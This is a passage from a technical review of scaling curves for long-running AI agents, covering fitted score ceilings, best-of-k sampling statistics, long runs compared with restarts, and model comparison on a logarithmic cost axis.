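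Ranking the models by the ceilings in the last column would put GLM-5.1 first, 16 points above Opus 4.8, although it was 14 points behind Opus after 12 hours. GLM-5.1's curve was still nearly straight against log time, so the middle of an S-curve of almost any height could fit it. Lowering its 12-hour score by 0.1 would reduce its ceiling from 71.4 to about 66. Opus's curve had flattened more, so its ceiling is less uncertain, but raising its 12-hour score by half a point would move the ceiling from 55.4 to 58.0.

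Fits to the full curve would be steadier than these, but they can't supply information about hours that nobody has observed. A simple check is to ask when the fitted curve would come close to its own ceiling. Reaching a share x takes

t = tmid × (x / (1 − x))^(1/β)

The time an agent needs to get 90 per cent of the way to its ceiling is its midpoint multiplied by 9^(1/β). Opus 4.8 would need about eight hours, which is within the 12-hour run. GPT-5.5, with a β of about 0.54, would need about 49 hours. GLM-5.1, with a β of 0.36 and a midpoint of nine hours, would need about 160 days. If an agent would approach its ceiling only long after the run ended, that ceiling comes from the formula and shouldn't be read as a measurement.

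Even a well-measured ceiling depends on the whole setup, not just the model. When the ByteDance team ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context limit of a million tokens instead of 200,000, the average score was 5.8 points higher after two hours and still 4.4 points higher after 12. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), which tests agents on circuit design, changing how much the model reasons made a larger difference. At the two highest reasoning settings, the model's pass rate rose by another 10 and 6 points between hours two and six. At the three lower settings it didn't rise at all, so a curve fitted there would give the same model a much lower ceiling.

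### Tests by other researchers

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark to compare a single agent with teams of agents that divide up the work. The teams progressed more slowly at first, while they hired and planned. Teams with two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours of calculated running time and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12-hour window. The comparison doesn't show which formula describes the curves.

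A more direct test of the formulas comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on feedback about its answers. Researchers use the same two formulas there, but with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of working time. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a log-sigmoid curve and a log-linear line to the early part of training and checked both against the later part. The two agreed closely within the fitted range. Beyond that range, the better predictor varied with the training data and the subject being tested, and the log-sigmoid's fitted ceilings did not establish real limits.

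The ByteDance team could do the same kind of test for agents at work with its existing 72-hour runs. It could fit each formula to the first 12 hours of those 18 tasks, fix the parameters, and compare the predictions with the scores at hour 72. If the differences were as large as in the Opus calculation, even 18 tasks would be enough to favour either a ceiling or continued growth.

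## Telling learning apart from repeated attempts

A formula could correctly predict the score at hour 72 without explaining why the score rises. An agent that starts from scratch every hour and keeps its best result also has a rising best-so-far curve, because each attempt is another chance to beat the record. To show that an agent learns during a run, a tester has to show that it does better than it would with independent attempts. Whether the agent learns also affects how to spend money on compute, because independent attempts can run side by side and finish in an hour, while an agent that learns from its earlier work needs one long run.

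### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p in one attempt, and each attempt is independent of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 5 per cent for one attempt, 40 per cent for ten, 64 per cent for 20 and 99.4 per cent for 100. Doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance at first, but adds little once the chance is close to 100 per cent. The curve is therefore S-shaped against the logarithm of k, even though every attempt is equally likely to succeed.

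### The best of k scores

On an open-ended task, the best score from k attempts takes the place of pass@k. Let F(x) be the probability that one attempt scores at most x. All k attempts score at most x with probability F(x)^k. When k is large, this is close to zero unless F(x) is close to 1, so the best of k depends almost entirely on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how rare the very high scores are. A good approximation to the best of k is the score xₖ that one attempt in k exceeds:

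1 − F(xₖ) = 1/k

If scores have a maximum M, the best score from k attempts levels off near M as k grows. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and M, the best score averages M × k / (k + 1).

If the chance that an attempt scores above x is e^(−x/s), an exponential tail, then xₖ = s ln k. The best score therefore grows log-linearly, rising by about 0.69s each time the number of attempts doubles.

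If the chance of exceeding x is (c/x)^q, a heavy tail, then xₖ = c k^(1/q). This is a power law with exponent 1/q.

The table shows the average best score from k attempts for four invented distributions, each with an average score of 1 for a single attempt. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. In the heavy-tailed column, a score twice as high is ten times as rare.

| Attempts | Even spread from 0 to 2 | Bell curve | Exponential tail | Heavy tail |
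|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 14.5 |

The heavy-tailed scores soon start to double with every tenfold increase in attempts, as run A's do. An agent that learned nothing could therefore have produced run A.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reviews the theorem behind these patterns. If the best of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution, that distribution must be the Weibull (for tails like that of the even spread), the Gumbel, or the Fréchet (for heavy tails). The exponential and the bell curve both lead to the Gumbel, but at different speeds. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates the best of k draws from a bell curve as growing with √(2 ln k), which is slower than ln k. *Predicting and improving test-time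 scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) measured the rewards of many responses to the same prompt and found that their upper tails closely followed a bell curve. The rewards of day-long agent runs may have different tails.

As with run A, the shape of the curve depends on the choice of score. If speedups are heavy-tailed, their logarithms have an exponential tail, while the share of running time saved can't exceed 1. So the shape of a curve can't show whether an agent is learning.

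### Why benchmark averages rise so regularly

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made repeated sampling a standard subject of research. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from models that are now very old, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, each attempt was a full agent run. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56 per cent with 250. The best published system at the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt.

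Coverage c often rose nearly in a straight line against the logarithm of k. Brown and colleagues described the curves with

c ≈ exp(a k^b)

where a and b are negative, so coverage approaches 1 as k grows. The fit was poor for some models on a test of formal proofs. Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on the logarithmic axis.

This regularity is puzzling, because the chance of failing a single problem falls exponentially with k, far faster than the average failure rate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced it to the spread of difficulty. If f(p) describes how single-attempt success rates vary across problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is

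∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, only problems with very small p still matter, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). If f(p) is close to Cp^(b−1) near zero, the integral is about

C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for a given b. The average failure rate is therefore a power law, although no single problem follows one. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this particular pile-up of very hard problems.

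They checked the account on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts that researchers had used to try to get past models' safeguards. Each problem's failure rate fell exponentially, as expected. One model, Llama 3 8B, had not shown a power law on the harmful prompts. Every prompt got past its safeguards within the allowed attempts, so it had no concentration of prompts that almost never worked.

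A simple example connects this to the *EdgeBench* curve. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1) and the share of problems solved is

k / (k + 1) = 1 / (1 + 1/k)

This is exactly the log-sigmoid from the previous section, with a ceiling of 1, a midpoint of one attempt and β = 1. Repeated guessing on a mixed set of tasks can therefore produce the same formula that the ByteDance team derived from a theory of learning.

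All these curves assume that someone can pick out the best attempt. Brown and colleagues found that coverage on a mathematics test rose from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent between 100 and 10,000 samples. When voting or a scoring model chose the answers without an automatic check, accuracy rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent over the same range. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in agents, which often produced a correct answer in one of several parallel runs but then chose a different one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains that an imperfect scorer still works when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one, and that drawing more samples raises both scores.

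### A reference line that works on any scale

Counting wins avoids the problem of choosing a scale, because a higher speedup also means a higher logarithm and a larger share of time saved. Suppose two contestants make independent attempts at the same quality, kₐ for one and k_b for the other, and each keeps its best. Every one of the kₐ + k_b attempts is equally likely to be the best of all, so, leaving ties aside,

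P(a wins) = kₐ / (kₐ + k_b)

No property of the score distribution appears in this formula. The Elo system, the chess rating mentioned earlier, converts a rating difference D into a chance of winning:

P(a wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Setting the two equal gives

D = 400 log₁₀(kₐ / k_b)

Doubling the attempts therefore adds about 120 points to the rating, and making ten times as many adds 400. If an agent only makes independent attempts, its rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of attempts, at a slope we can calculate in advance. An agent whose rating rises faster than this gains more from extra time than it would from independent attempts. If the rating rises more slowly, the agent would do better to start again.

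The line is less reliable early in a run. If an agent needs an hour to produce its first working program, its rating rises sharply during that hour even if it learns nothing afterwards. The comparison makes sense only once a run is long enough for at least one full attempt.

### Two weeks of a programming contest

In June 2026, researchers used this line to judge agents on RectJoin, the task in a two-week contest held in 2022 by AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. Each program starts with marked dots on a grid. It repeatedly chooses three dots and an empty grid point that together form a rectangle, either upright or tilted by 45 degrees, then marks the new point and draws the outline. Dots far from the centre are worth more, and nobody knows the highest possible score. Contestants could submit many programs, and the leaderboard kept each person's best. They worked without coding agents,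 because these were not yet widely available.

The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex five times each, with each run lasting 24 hours. The agents could submit programs, see the scores and revise their work. If an agent stopped early, the researchers resumed the same session. Some runs used up to 100 million tokens. For the human comparison, the researchers used the records of contestants who finished in the top 10 and top 50.

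To compare the top 10 contestants after 24 hours with Claude after five hours, for example, they paired each contestant with every Claude run and counted how often the contestant's best score so far was higher. They then fitted one set of ratings to all the win rates, which put the agents and people at every stage on the same scale.

Both agents improved quickly for a few hours and then flattened. By the end of the day, their ratings were rising more slowly than the repeated-sampling line. The contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days. Over that longer period, their ratings rose faster than the line, and they eventually passed the agents by a large margin.

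The task is unlikely to explain the flattening, since the contestants' later scores show that much better programs existed. If an agent's rating rises by less than 120 points between hours 12 and 24, two fresh 12-hour runs would be a better use of the time. But the researchers calculated the reference line instead of restarting the agents, so the experiment doesn't show how well restarts would have done.

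The human side of the comparison is weaker. The researchers chose people by their final rank, which favours those who made late breakthroughs. A matching group of agents would be the best ten of many runs, but the comparison includes all five runs of each system. The human curves also count calendar time from the start of the contest, so someone who began on the third day would have a steep curve afterwards, for the same reason as the invented Factorio agent that wasted its first 500 steps. Neither problem changes the fact that the agents' curves flattened, but that evidence comes from ten runs of at most a day each, by two systems on one task, and newer models have since overtaken both systems.

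Zheng and colleagues cite a September 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, which found that continuing a long session eventually yields smaller gains than independent sampling.

### One long run against six short ones

On 17 of the *EdgeBench* tasks, the ByteDance team compared one continuous 12-hour run by Claude Opus 4.8 with six separate two-hour attempts. In the continuous run, the model kept its files, its results and the record of the feedback it had received. The team deleted everything between the separate attempts and counted only the best one. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points, compared with 36.1 for the best of six, and it also stayed ahead at the intermediate times.

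The team concluded that agents learn from experience beyond repeated sampling. The 6.9-point gap shows that what the agent carried over was valuable, but that included both knowledge, such as which approaches had failed, and finished work. If a program takes four hours to write, an agent working for 12 hours will finish it even if it learns nothing, while no two-hour attempt will. Many *EdgeBench* tasks are large enough for this to matter.

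The restarts also don't eliminate learning, because an agent can learn a good deal in two hours. *SEAR* (2026) made a similar comparison with agents that develop robot control policies, and warns that such a test compares two ways of dividing a budget. *EdgeBench*'s 6.9 points could therefore understate the effect of learning, because agents also learn during the short runs, or overstate it, because the long run also benefits from saved work.

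A count of records gives a separate check on whether attempts are independent. Among n independent attempts, the latest is the best so far with probability 1/n, so the expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For the 224 attempts GPT-5.5 made in the gravitational-wave run, this is about 6, far below the 27 clear improvements it achieved. Independent attempts would almost never produce so many, so the agent was clearly building on its earlier versions. But the count doesn't rule out that it was making random changes to its best program, which could also set many records.

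The team's account of the run is better evidence of learning. The grader scored parts of the answer separately. When broad changes stopped helping, the agent saw that the motion of the two objects was the weakest part of its answer and concentrated on their masses. Over the next hour, 17 submissions raised that part's score from 64.2 to 89.0. Later the agent stopped changing its model of the motion and corrected the remaining errors one at a time.

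The team's comparison of context lengths offers some evidence about where an agent keeps its experience. The advantage Opus 4.8 got from the million-token limit shrank slightly between hours two and 12. If the limit had helped mainly by letting the model remember more of a long run, that advantage should have grown as the record got longer. Both versions could save files and progress notes outside the context, and these probably preserved much of what mattered. The extra context may have helped more with reading a large task at the start. The gap may also have narrowed because both versions were running out of easier points.

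### How far the two results conflict

The contest and *EdgeBench* results can both be true. *EdgeBench* compares totals after 12 hours, while the contest result is about how fast the agents were still improving near hour 24. An agent that learns a lot by hour eight and then gets stuck would beat the six short attempts and still fall below the reference line at hour 24. *EdgeBench* also averages points, so a few large gains can decide the result, whereas the rating doesn't depend on margins.

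The tasks are probably the most important difference. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) gives a formula that shows why. Let F(t) be the probability that an agent finishes a task within t hours. One run of B hours succeeds with probability F(B). If the tester restarts the agent every c hours, and B is a whole number of such periods, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − F(c))^(B/c)

Suppose an agent finds the right approach within an hour half the time and otherwise never recovers. A 12-hour run then succeeds 50 per cent of the time, while at least one of six two-hour runs succeeds 98 per cent of the time. If another task always takes the agent three to five hours, the 12-hour run always succeeds and the two-hour runs never do. The contest rewards a clever idea in a fairly short program, so it may be closer to the first case, while large engineering tasks are closer to the second.

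*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in November with newer models. Its benchmark asks agents to speed up the software that trains and runs AI models. On six tasks, the study compared one run of 12 or 24 hours with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total time on graphics processors. The best of four short runs reached 102.6 per cent of the long run's score on single computations, 96.9 per cent on larger components and 77.3 per cent on complete systems.

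The better approach also depended on the model. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three. These figures are rough because there were two tasks of each size, but they make it unlikely that either approach is better for all agents. *SEAR* also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better with the best of three short sessions than with one long one.

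Zheng and colleagues have the largest sample, though they replayed recorded runs rather than making new ones. They used *AutoLab* and FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit. Switching from an active run to a fresh one after a tenth of the budget lowered the score by 5.8 points on *AutoLab* and 5.1 on FrontierSWE, even when they kept the better of the two runs' scores. On *AutoLab*, continuing still scored 6.2 points higher than restarting after the agent had gone 30 per cent of the budget without improving. Restarting helped when the agent had quit, adding 4.4 and 3.5 points respectively, because it used time that would otherwise have gone unused.

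These replays are strong evidence that agents do more than resample. They are also consistent with the contest result, because they average over many tasks and *AutoLab*'s limits are 12 hours or less. The evidence so far suggests that agents benefit from their earlier work for at least several hours on most large tasks, but that on some smaller ones they get stuck early enough that starting over works better.

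Groups of agents provide further evidence that experience is useful. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange notes and files in a shared folder while they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. When agents worked alone, it took about four times as many of them to solve the same number of puzzles. However, independent agents could do better when compute was limited or progress was hard to measure.

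Too much sharing can also hurt results. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 100 agents into separate teams of ten and kept the best team's result. This beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks and a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tested that setup. Agents within a team gain from shared discoveries, and if one team settles on a bad idea, the others can still succeed.

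### The control to run

To find out whether an agent is learning, a tester should compare one long run with sets of shorter fresh runs, trying several run lengths and giving each set the same total budget as the long run. *EdgeBench* tried only two-hour restarts, and two six-hour runs might have come closer to the continuous score. The comparison should match tokens and the resources used by experiments as well as hours, since *SEAR* notes that separate restarts can use different amounts of each. The tester should also apply the same rule to agents that quit early in the long run and in the restarts, and tell every agent its actual time limit.

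The short runs should be more numerous than the comparison strictly needs, because a single best-of-six result is noisy. With N short runs, sorted from the lowest score x₁ to the highest x_N, the average best of k is

Σ xᵢ × (i − 1 choose k − 1) / (N choose k)

where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a, and the sum starts at i = k. Twelve two-hour runs give 924 different groups of six, and the formula averages over all of them. Brown and colleagues used the pass-or-fail version of this formula to estimate coverage.

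The best run needs to be scored again on fresh test cases, because noise may have inflated the score that got it picked. This is especially important when comparing several short runs with one long run, since several runs give more chances to pick a lucky result. In *SEAR*, the attempt with the best score was often the one that had overfit the cases used to choose among attempts.

A simpler check uses only wins and losses. If extra time helps no more than extra attempts would, a 24-hour run should beat a separate 12-hour run two-thirds of the time, whatever the task or the scale of its score. Results from different tasks can therefore be pooled, with each tie counted as half a win. About 50 independent pairs of runs would be just enough to distinguish an 80 per cent win rate from two-thirds.

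The tester needs two more groups of fresh runs to separate knowledge from saved work. Halfway through a long run, the tester copies the agent's files, without its notes or history, and gives them to a fresh agent, which works for the remaining time. Another fresh agent gets the notes but none of the files. If the agent with the files does as well as the original, the long run's advantage came mostly from work already done. If the agent with only the notes does better than one that starts with nothing, the original learned something about the task that another agent can use.

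## Comparing models on a logarithmic cost axis

When the curves of two models cross, the better model depends on the budget. METR's survey of capability measures lists several ways to reduce such curves to one number, and different methods can rank the models differently on the same data. Researchers also disagree about how impressive a straight line on a logarithmic cost axis is.

### Two curves that cross

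Suppose the delivery firm now wants shorter routes. It tries agents built on two invented models, Sprint and Marathon, and scores each by the percentage of fuel its best routes save. After x dollars of spending, the scores are

Sprint: S = 10x / (x + 10)

Marathon: S = 20x / (x + 100)

Both curves are log-sigmoids with β = 1. Sprint's saving approaches 10 per cent and reaches half of that at \$10. Marathon's saving approaches 20 per cent and reaches half of that at \$100. The curves cross at \$80, where both models save 8.9 per cent.

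| Measure | Sprint | Marathon | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for \$10 | 5.0 | 1.8 | Sprint |
| Score for \$1,000 | 9.9 | 18.2 | Marathon |
| Score at the plateau | 8.9 | 19.0 | Marathon |
| Cost of saving 5 per cent | \$10 | \$33 | Sprint |
| Cost of saving 10 per cent | out of reach | \$100 | Marathon |
| Exponent at \$100 | 0.09 | 0.50 | Marathon |
| Net value if a point is worth \$10 | \$47 | \$17 | Sprint |
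| Net value if a point is worth \$100 | \$810 | \$1,206 | Marathon |

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed budget, which favours Sprint if the budget is below \$80 and Marathon if it is above. Many also let models use different amounts of computation. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said on the podcast No Priors (*Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, 2026) that this made GPT-5.5 look only slightly better than GPT-5.4 when it came out. At the highest settings, GPT-5.4 thought for much longer, which the published table of scores didn't show. With equal thinking time, he said, GPT-5.5 was far ahead.

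Measuring each model at its plateau avoids choosing one budget for both. In the table, the plateau is the point where doubling the budget adds less than half a point to the score, which is about \$84 for Sprint and \$1,850 for Marathon. Marathon's higher score therefore cost 22 times as much. A plateau may also take too long to find. Noam Brown said that recent models, with a good scaffold, can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks, while new models come out every two or three months.

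Comparing what two models cost to reach the same score shows which is cheaper for a given job, but this only works for scores that both can reach. A firm that compared the two models only at a 5 per cent saving would not learn that Marathon can save 15 per cent.

The exponent doesn't measure how high a curve is. Marathon has a higher exponent than Sprint at every budget. At \$10, Marathon's exponent is 0.91 and Sprint's is 0.50, even though Marathon has saved much less fuel. As with the Factorio slopes, a slow start raises the exponent.

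Net value is the value of the score minus the spending. If each percentage point is worth v dollars to the firm, it should choose x to maximise

vS − x

The firm's best choice is to spend about \$22 on Sprint if a point is worth \$10, and about \$347 on Marathon if a point is worth \$100. It should switch from Sprint to Marathon when a point is worth about \$27. METR also expresses this measure as an adjusted score, which is the score that would be just as valuable if it cost nothing. When a point is worth \$100, the adjusted scores are 8.1 for Sprint and 12.1 for Marathon.

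Net value is the best guide for a buyer who knows what a point is worth, because it is calculated at each model's own best budget. People who publish benchmarks don't know what a point is worth to each reader, since readers use the models for different things. It is better for them to publish the whole curve, as Noam Brown's talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes, or at least scores at several matched budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend for tracking progress. Brown said researchers at the labs agree but keep publishing single scores because everyone expects them.

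### Cheaper, higher or steeper

A new model can improve on an old one by reaching the same scores for less money, which moves its curve to the left. A version of Sprint that cost a tenth as much would save 5 per cent of the fuel for \$1, but it would still never save more than 10 per cent. A new model can also have a higher ceiling, which lets it reach scores the old one could not reach at any cost, or a steeper curve, which means it gains more from each tenfold increase in spending.

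A cut in costs and a uniform rise in score are hard to tell apart on a short stretch of curve. If the score follows S = a + b ln x, where x is the amount spent, cutting all costs by a factor of ten adds b ln 10 to the score at every budget, which is the same as raising the whole line by that amount. The two changes look different only where the curves level off.

How steep a curve is also depends on the axis. If costs fall by a factor of ten, the start of the curve becomes ten times steeper on a linear cost axis, but on a logarithmic axis the curve shifts left and keeps its shape. In AISI's study of multi-step cyber attacks, Folkerts and colleagues treated steeper early slopes as a sign that newer models use tokens more efficiently. They treated continued progress past the point where an older model levels off as a sign of deeper specialist skill. METR quotes them as saying that both token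 efficiency and specialist skill had probably improved.

Results on individual tasks separate changes in reach, reliability and efficiency better than an average curve does. McFadyen and colleagues estimated these changes from one model generation to the next on six benchmarks, including AISI's narrow cyber tasks, after allowing for each task's difficulty.

Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks, with the largest increases on FrontierMath and the cyber tasks. They were more consistent on all but HealthBench. They used clearly fewer tokens on four benchmarks, but there was no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, the cyber tasks and TerminalBench, the increase in solvable tasks came mainly from harder tasks. The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because it rests on 12 problems and the newer models may have seen some of them in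 training.

Average token use can hide a gain in efficiency. Suppose an old model solves only an easy task, using a million tokens. A newer model solves the same task with half a million tokens and a harder one with five million. The newer model is twice as efficient on the easy task, but it uses an average of 2.75 million tokens per solved task. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model had solved, and found the same overall pattern.

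The main change between these generations was therefore a higher score at the same cost, rather than the same score at a lower cost. Comparing models by the cost of reaching a fixed score would miss much of this progress, because it leaves out tasks the older model couldn't do at all. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

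How each model uses its token budget also affects the size of the gap. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed number of tokens among ten separate attempts, newer models tended to benefit less than older ones on all five benchmarks. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Comparing models by their best of ten attempts would therefore show a smaller lead for the newer models than comparing them by single long runs.

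### Ord's objection to the logarithmic axis

In January 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, argued that many people were misreading OpenAI's results for the o1 and o3 models. Both are now far behind the best models, but his argument applies to any straight line on a logarithmic cost axis, where equal gains require exponentially rising spending.

Brute force, in which a program keeps trying the same basic approach until something works, typically needs exponentially more compute as accuracy rises. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart in which accuracy on a school mathematics contest rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. Ord compared that line with the repeated-sampling curves from *Large Language Monkeys*, which also look roughly straight between about 20 and 80 per cent. He guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but OpenAI's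 chart wasn't enough to confirm this.

Ord's other example was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. The best o1 result was 32 per cent, and a few months later o3 reached 88 per cent. But the highest-scoring version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1. It cost about \$3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about \$3. OpenAI had also trained o3 specifically for these puzzles, and nobody had tested the two models at the same cost.

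To put the gap in perspective, Ord estimated how fast costs were falling. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and the compute itself became about 1.4 times cheaper. Together these cut costs by a factor of about four a year. A factor of 1,000 would then take

ln 1,000 / ln 4 ≈ 5 years

By this estimate, o3's score was an early look at what the same money would buy around 2030, not evidence that five years of progress had taken place in three months.

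Ord wanted to see a higher ceiling or a steeper slope instead, and gave an example of a steeper slope from game-playing programs. With b possible moves at each turn, looking d turns ahead means examining about b^d positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that can't affect the decision and can halve the exponent, to b^(d/2). With the same amount of computation, the program can then look twice as far ahead, so the slope doubles on a logarithmic cost axis. Making the computer ten times faster would move the line to the left without changing its slope.

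Ord was right about the arithmetic, and right that there was no fair comparison between o1 and o3. But whether exponential costs make progress disappointing depends on how prices change, what kinds of tasks the benchmark contains and how much the results are worth.

### Falling prices and longer tasks

Suppose p is the cost of a fixed amount of effective computation, so that it falls when either hardware or algorithms improve. The log-linear formula becomes

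S = a + b ln(x / p)

If p falls by a factor of four each year, the score at constant spending rises by b ln 4 points a year. For run B, the invented log-linear run with b = 1.95, the gain is 2.7 points a year. The rise is steady because the falling cost offsets the exponential growth in the computation needed, so the gains stop if costs stop falling.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated a much faster fall in cost than Ord did. He said on the No Priors podcast that the cost of solving a particular hard mathematics problem probably falls by a factor of 10 to 100 with each new model. At a factor of 10 per model, a 1,000-fold drop would take three releases, or less than a year. Brown was guessing aloud about one problem, and he works for the company that sells the models, so his figure isn't a good estimate for tasks in general.

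Falling prices are more useful to people who can wait than to people who want the best available result now. A 2026 study by Gundlach and colleagues, cited by METR, found that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while frontier results keep requiring larger budgets.

Costs may also rise because models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this case, in which the work would also take a person longer, from one in which compute costs more relative to paying a person for the same task. AI becomes less cost-effective compared with human labor only in the second case.

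In the earlier invented benchmark, the score rose in a straight line against the logarithm of tokens even though an hour's worth of human work always took the same number of tokens. Ord's warning applies much more strongly to o3 on ARC-AGI, where the puzzles stayed the same size and a person would still have charged about \$3.

Another worry about these lines is that they will soon flatten. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher Joel Becker and a co-author recall that METR staff thought RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks, was far too hard for models such as o1-preview. When the first scores rose steadily, Becker and his colleagues expected the curve to flatten, and there was a slight sign of levelling between 12 and 20 attempts. They collected more data, and the line kept rising.

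This is a good reason not to assume a ceiling, but it doesn't answer Ord's objection, because costs still rise exponentially if the straight line continues. The RE-Bench graph also included separate attempts. Becker and the co-author add that performance within a single attempt typically levels off against the logarithm of time, though a scaffold can avoid this by starting new attempts and keeping the best.

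### Whether returns can beat the logarithm

A reader of Becker's post expected returns to be logarithmic at best and linked to *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a forum post about how much an agent gains by thinking longer. Its clearest result is a proof about repeated attempts. Let X be the quality of one attempt, M the best of k attempts, E the average over many repetitions, and λ any positive number. Then

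e^(λE[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)] ≤ k × E[e^(λX)]

The first step is Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of upward-bending curves. The second holds because the largest of k positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives

E[M] ≤ (ln k + ln E[e^(λX)]) / λ

For a fixed λ, only the ln k term grows with the number of attempts k, so the best result grows at most logarithmically. The proof fails if E[e^(λX)] is infinite for every λ > 0, which is true of the heavy-tailed distributions that produced a power law in the earlier comparison of repeated attempts.

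The post makes less rigorous arguments about other ways of thinking. When an agent plans ahead through a tree of choices, searching one level deeper multiplies the work by the number of options at each step. If every level adds the same benefit, returns are logarithmic. Returns can be worse than logarithmic if the agent tries its most promising ideas first. For example, if each idea is worth half as much as the one before, all of them together are worth no more than twice the first.

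The post's proof is correct, but it covers only thinking without gathering new information. A coding agent gets new information whenever it runs a test, and the studies comparing long runs with restarts found that agents usually do better by building on earlier work than by starting again. The argument about search trees also depends on equal gains at each level, a strong assumption, as noted in the post. In a mathematical proof, for example, most of the value may come with the last step.

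The scale of the score matters here too, since run A's speedup beats logarithmic growth but the logarithm of its speedup doesn't.

A limit on growth over many attempts also doesn't rule out good returns at the beginning. While success is still unlikely, the chance of it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. If someone can reliably check the answer, the average cost of a solution is

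cost of one attempt / chance of success

METR credits this measure, cost-of-pass, to Erol and colleagues. It is useful for judging a search for a single valuable answer, such as a proof of a famous conjecture.

### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for nearly 80 years when OpenAI (2026) announced in May 2026 that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with many more such pairs.

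After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of compute. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, the resulting chart shows that the internal model succeeded only about half the time even with the most compute. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) found that longer reasoning raised the success rate faster than independent attempts would. Ord couldn't make this comparison with brute force for o1. The curve probably also overstates the model's ability, though, because OpenAI tested a problem that it already knew the model could solve.

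The successful run itself was probably cheap. OpenAI published about 120 pages of summarised reasoning. Rybin assumed the full text was 20 times as long, or at most one to two million tokens. At \$50 per million tokens, the highest basic price Rybin knew of, the run would cost no more than \$100, and at the price of GPT-5.5 Pro about \$540. Noam Brown also described the budget as "dirt cheap". If a \$100 run succeeds half the time, the average cost of a solution is \$200.

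Understanding AI reports that GPT-5.5, an older model, also disproved the conjecture after a small hint from the mathematician Xiao Ma. Noam Brown thought GPT-5.5 could probably do it without a hint, for somewhere between \$1,000 and \$100,000, if a scaffold made it list possible strategies and investigate each one. If that range and Rybin's \$100 figure are right, the internal model's cost on this problem was 10 to 1,000 times lower, which shifts its curve left by the same factor. Both figures are guesses, but even a tenfold shift would be a large improvement for one model generation.

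The cost of a single success leaves out failed attempts on other problems. OpenAI found this proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator" when companies don't disclose everything they tried. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves about one in 250 minor open problems (0.4 per cent) in a single attempt. At \$100 per attempt, each solution would cost \$25,000 on average. More attempts at the unsolved problems might not help, because Rybin thinks the model can solve a few of the problems and mostly can't solve the others.

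### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

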